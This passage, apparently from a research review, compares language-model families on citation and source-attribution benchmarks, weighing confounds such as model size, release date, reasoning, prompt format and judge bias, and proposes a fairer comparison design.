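| Gemma3-27B | 44.1 | 31.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.4 | 35.5 | 49.0 |
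| Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.5 | 23.5 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.7 | 49.5 | 59.0 |
| Molmo2-4B | 33.6 | 19.5 | 15.5 |
| Molmo2-8B | 34.8 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 53.1 | 42.5 | 39.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 22.5 | 17.5 | 36.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.4 | 56.5 | 58.0 |

No model reached 2% with JSON, so the format mattered far more than the model family. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that models find a cell by using the table's visible layout, which JSON lacks.

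The paper focuses on the 4-billion-parameter models and concludes that InternVL is the best family, but the full results are less clear. Among the largest models, Qwen leads by 10 points on images, while InternVL leads by 7 on Markdown. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning eliminates the Markdown lead. Larger models also don't always do better, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and InternVL models did worse than the 4-billion-parameter ones with the direct prompt.

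Some of the figures for the smallest InternVL model are also doubtful. When the prompt included a worked example, the model reportedly chose the right cell in 52.6% of the image tests but the right column in only 16.4%. A model that finds the right cell has also found the right column, so these figures are hard to reconcile. With the direct prompt, its F1 score, which penalizes extra cells, was lower than that of the Qwen model of the same size on both images (0.44 against 0.48) and Markdown (0.27 against 0.38).

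### Size and release date

Families differ in model size and release date, and either could produce a gap that looks like a family difference. Size cannot explain the gap between Qwen3 and Llama in CiteControl, because Qwen3-32B scored 27 points higher than Llama-3.3-70B on MuSiQue with less than half as many parameters.

Other citation tests also show that larger or more capable models are not always better. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) asked models to name court decisions from memory, and larger models within a family did only modestly better. No model scored above 7 out of 100. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models check legal citations for errors. The hardest errors were citations to the wrong part of the right case, and Claude Opus 4.6 found fewer of these than the cheaper Claude Sonnet models did.

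Release date is a more plausible explanation for Qwen3's lead, because Qwen3 came out in 2025 and the Llama models in 2024. Older Qwen models did much worse on Tang and colleagues' benchmark. On questions that need several documents, Qwen2-57B had an F1 score of 13.6, compared with 41.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. This reversal means that a result for one generation of a family may not apply to the next, but it does not prove that Qwen improved, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring.

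Newer models can also do worse than older ones. GPT-5.4-mini's quotations fully supported 60.3% of its claims in *Verifiable by Construction*, compared with 78.3% for the older GPT-5-mini. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, GPT-4o had the best recall of the hardest errors on one of the two test sets, ahead of GPT-5, which came out more than a year later.

In CiteControl, the best evidence that model families differ in ways that size, date and reasoning do not explain comes from Phi-4 and Llama-3.3-70B. Both models date from December 2024, and neither wrote out its reasoning. Phi-4 is a fifth of the size of Llama-3.3-70B, yet it scored 26 points higher on MuSiQue and 11 points higher on NeoQA.

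### Reasoning and prompt format

In CiteControl, all the Qwen3 and GPT models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and none of the Llama, Phi and Mistral models did, so the benchmark can't show how much of Qwen3's lead over Llama comes from reasoning. Reasoning is at least not necessary for good citations on MuSiQue, where Phi-4 scored higher than the similarly sized Qwen3-14B (75.4% against 69.7%). Phi-4 scored lower than Qwen3-14B on NeoQA (72.2% against 79.7%).

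Seo and colleagues compared reasoning and standard models from the same developer. Perplexity's reasoning model misrepresented its sources in 18.0% of citations, compared with 34.1% for the standard model, but it also gave half as many citations and may have left out the doubtful ones. The two xAI models differed by at most 2.1 points on any measure.

Reasoning is also sometimes associated with worse results. In Tang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini cited sources less well than GPT-4o in all six types of task. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) found that models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became worse at recalling the details of publications. In ViTaB-A, a step-by-step prompt more than doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's score on Markdown tables but slightly lowered the scores of the smallest Gemma and Molmo models. Comparing model families only with reasoning,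 or only without it, can therefore favour one family.

The effect of prompt format also differs between model families. *Grounding Long-Context Reasoning with Contextual Normalization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested two older models on looking up values in a list. Changing how the entries were written had opposite effects on Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Differences in how often each format appeared in the training data did not clearly explain this.

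The prompt also affects how models compare. *Verifiable by Construction* tested a rewritten prompt that required quotations for every point in a sentence. Support improved for most models, but by different amounts. Some of the gap between Claude and GPT may therefore reflect how each model interpreted the original instructions. A developer who can adjust the prompt may care more about each model's best score than about its score with a shared prompt.

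### Exposure to the test documents

A model that encountered the test documents in training may find the evidence more easily. These are five models' scores in Buchmann and Gurevych's test without documents, using word overlap with the correct answer for RepliQA and MuSiQue and the share of correct answers for NeoQA:

| Model | RepliQA | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 | 36.0 | 46.7 |
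| GPT-5-mini | 14.4 | 34.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.5 | 24.9 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 | 17.9 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.3 | 12.0 | 33.7 |

The models scored about the same on RepliQA, whose documents are invented, but GPT-5.2 scored three times as high as Llama on MuSiQue, which uses real Wikipedia articles. Prior knowledge was associated with better citations on MuSiQue, so it may account for some of GPT-5.2's lead there. It probably explains much less of the gap between Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, since they differed by only six points when tested without documents but by 27 in filtered recall.

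The NeoQA scores are harder to interpret because they reflect how often and how accurately a model guesses, as well as anything it learned in training. The events are invented, but a model can sometimes rule out implausible answers. Qwen3-32B scored below the 17% expected from random guessing, perhaps because it often declined to choose.

### Different questions for different models

Filtered recall on MuSiQue covers about 1,315 questions for Qwen3-32B but 715 for Llama-3.3-70B. If Llama's questions were harder than Qwen's, its citations would look worse than they are.

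A retriever should score lower on harder questions, so its scores can be used to check whether one model's questions were harder than the other's. On the questions that Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly, the retriever Dragon found 71.9% of the evidence in MuSiQue and 69.3% in NeoQA. On those that Qwen3-32B answered correctly, it found 73.8% and 68.7%. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between the models, although a question that is easy for a retriever may still be hard for a language model.

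The results are similar for unfiltered scores, which include every question. Qwen3-32B still leads Llama-3.3-70B by 21 points on MuSiQue and 14 on NeoQA. But small differences can reverse. Phi-4 is slightly behind Qwen3-32B on MuSiQue with filtering and slightly ahead without it (64.7% against 62.5%).

Selection can affect claims as well as questions. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 792 sentences, but only 345 counted as claims. The model often worked quotations into its answers, so many sentences had too little content left to count once the software removed the citations. Its score therefore covers less than half of what it wrote, while GPT-5.4's score covers almost everything it wrote.

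### Judges and question writers from the same family

A judge model may be biased towards answers from its own family. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the main judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also one of the 14 models tested. The researchers repeated the judging with GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 and found no sign of this bias in DeepSeek's verdicts. The new verdicts agreed fairly well with DeepSeek's (kappa 0.79 for GPT-5-mini and 0.65 for Grok). But the researchers also used DeepSeek to select the guideline sections and identify which sentences were claims, and they could not rule out an effect from those steps. Seo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as their judge, and GPT-5 received one of the worse faithfulness scores, so a strong bias seems unlikely there too.

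A judge's strictness may matter more than its model family. Leung and colleagues tested a lenient judge, GPT-5.4-mini, and a strict one, GPT-OSS-120B. Both come from OpenAI, so choosing a judge from a neutral family would not remove differences in strictness.

CiteControl needs no judge, but GPT-4o wrote and screened the NeoQA questions. This could favour other OpenAI models if the same questions are easy for them. This advantage can't explain their whole lead, because GPT-5.2 also came first on MuSiQue, which dates from 2021, before GPT-4o was released.

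### Attention-based methods on Llama and Qwen

The table compares the models' own citations with three attention-based methods, which differ in how they select or weight a model's attention heads. The scores are filtered recall averaged over CiteControl's four datasets:

| Model | Own citations | ICR | QR | AT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.2 | 68.6 | 74.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1 | 60.6 | 69.5 | 69.5 |
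| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.7 | 78.0 | 87.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8 | 58.9 | 66.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9 | 61.4 | 84.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3 | 50.9 | 74.5 | 74.6 |

In each pair, Qwen's own citations were better, but all three attention-based methods worked better on Llama. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, QR and AT2 worked about as well on Qwen as on Llama when tested on RepliQA and MuSiQue. The gap came from the other two datasets, especially BoolQ-M, where the answer is a single "yes" or "no". On BoolQ-M, QR found the right passage for 99.9% of Llama's answers and 44.1% of Qwen's.

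AT2 reached 94.4% on the same Qwen answers, so Qwen's attention contains most of the necessary information. QR may have failed because it chose its heads from only 150 examples per dataset, whereas AT2 learned from all 3,394 training examples in BoolQ-M. For Qwen3-32B, ICR found only 15.0% of the correct BoolQ-M passages, barely better than the 10% expected from picking two of the 20 documents at random.

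Reasoning also complicates this comparison. A model that has already worked out the answer can draw on its reasoning for the final words instead of going back to the documents, which would lower the documents' attention scores. Qwen's scores rose when Buchmann and Gurevych hid the reasoning text, but the comparison with Llama may still be unequal because Qwen then processes an answer without the steps that led to it. A better test would have Qwen3 generate its answers without reasoning.

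The gap is also less consistent on longer texts. On questions about scientific articles, QR's top paragraphs supported 67.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 69.4% of Qwen3-8B's. On summaries of government reports, the figures were 85.0% for Llama and 67.2% for Qwen. But Llama's own citations were also better on these summaries (59.0% against 43.6%), so part of the gap may come from what each model wrote.

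Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that the models' design or training could explain the differences between model families. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) shows that training alone can change attention. It compared Qwen3 models that were trained further with relevant documents in the prompt to ones trained further without them. The models trained with documents later attended more to documents in the prompt, especially in the middle layers. The experiment did not test attribution, but an attribution method tuned on one version of a model may need new settings after the model is trained further.

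Results vary more between models for some methods than for others. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, TokenShapley did much better on Qwen3-8B than on Llama 3 8B, though the Llama scores were based on very few questions. Li and colleagues' ScoringModel had almost the same recall on the original FakeWiki questions for all nine target models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduces a method that traces an output to words in the prompt and parts of the model. The method outperformed existing ones on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, but it may still be less accurate on some of these families than on others.

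### How to isolate the effect of family

A fair comparison of citation quality would include several models from each family, matched as closely as possible in size and release date. Each model would receive the same documents in the same order, and models with optional reasoning would run both with and without it. Researchers would use several prompts and report each model's average and best scores. They would base the questions on newly invented documents, written by people or by models from several families, so that no family benefits from its training or from familiar wording.

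Researchers could check citations against a known list instead of using a judge. To solve the filtering problem, they could compare two models only on questions both answered correctly, or supply the answer, as ViTaB-A does. Supplying the answer keeps every question but tests whether a model can find evidence for a given answer, which may differ from citing while writing. In either case, a gap between families is convincing only if it is larger than the differences between prompts and between models of the same family.

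To compare an attribution method across families, researchers could give every model the same documents and the same finished answer, so that only the models' internal calculations differ. Methods such as QR and AT2 would need the same number of training examples for each model. For methods that measure influence, the correct source can depend on what each model learned in training. Using documents with invented facts would reduce this problem. Deleting each document in turn would give a separate reference score for every model.

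Even this design would not separate the effects of a family's architecture, training data and training methods. That would require training the same architecture in different ways, as *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* did on a small scale, or training different architectures on the same data. Outside researchers can do this with small open models, but not with models such as GPT or Claude, whose weights are not public.
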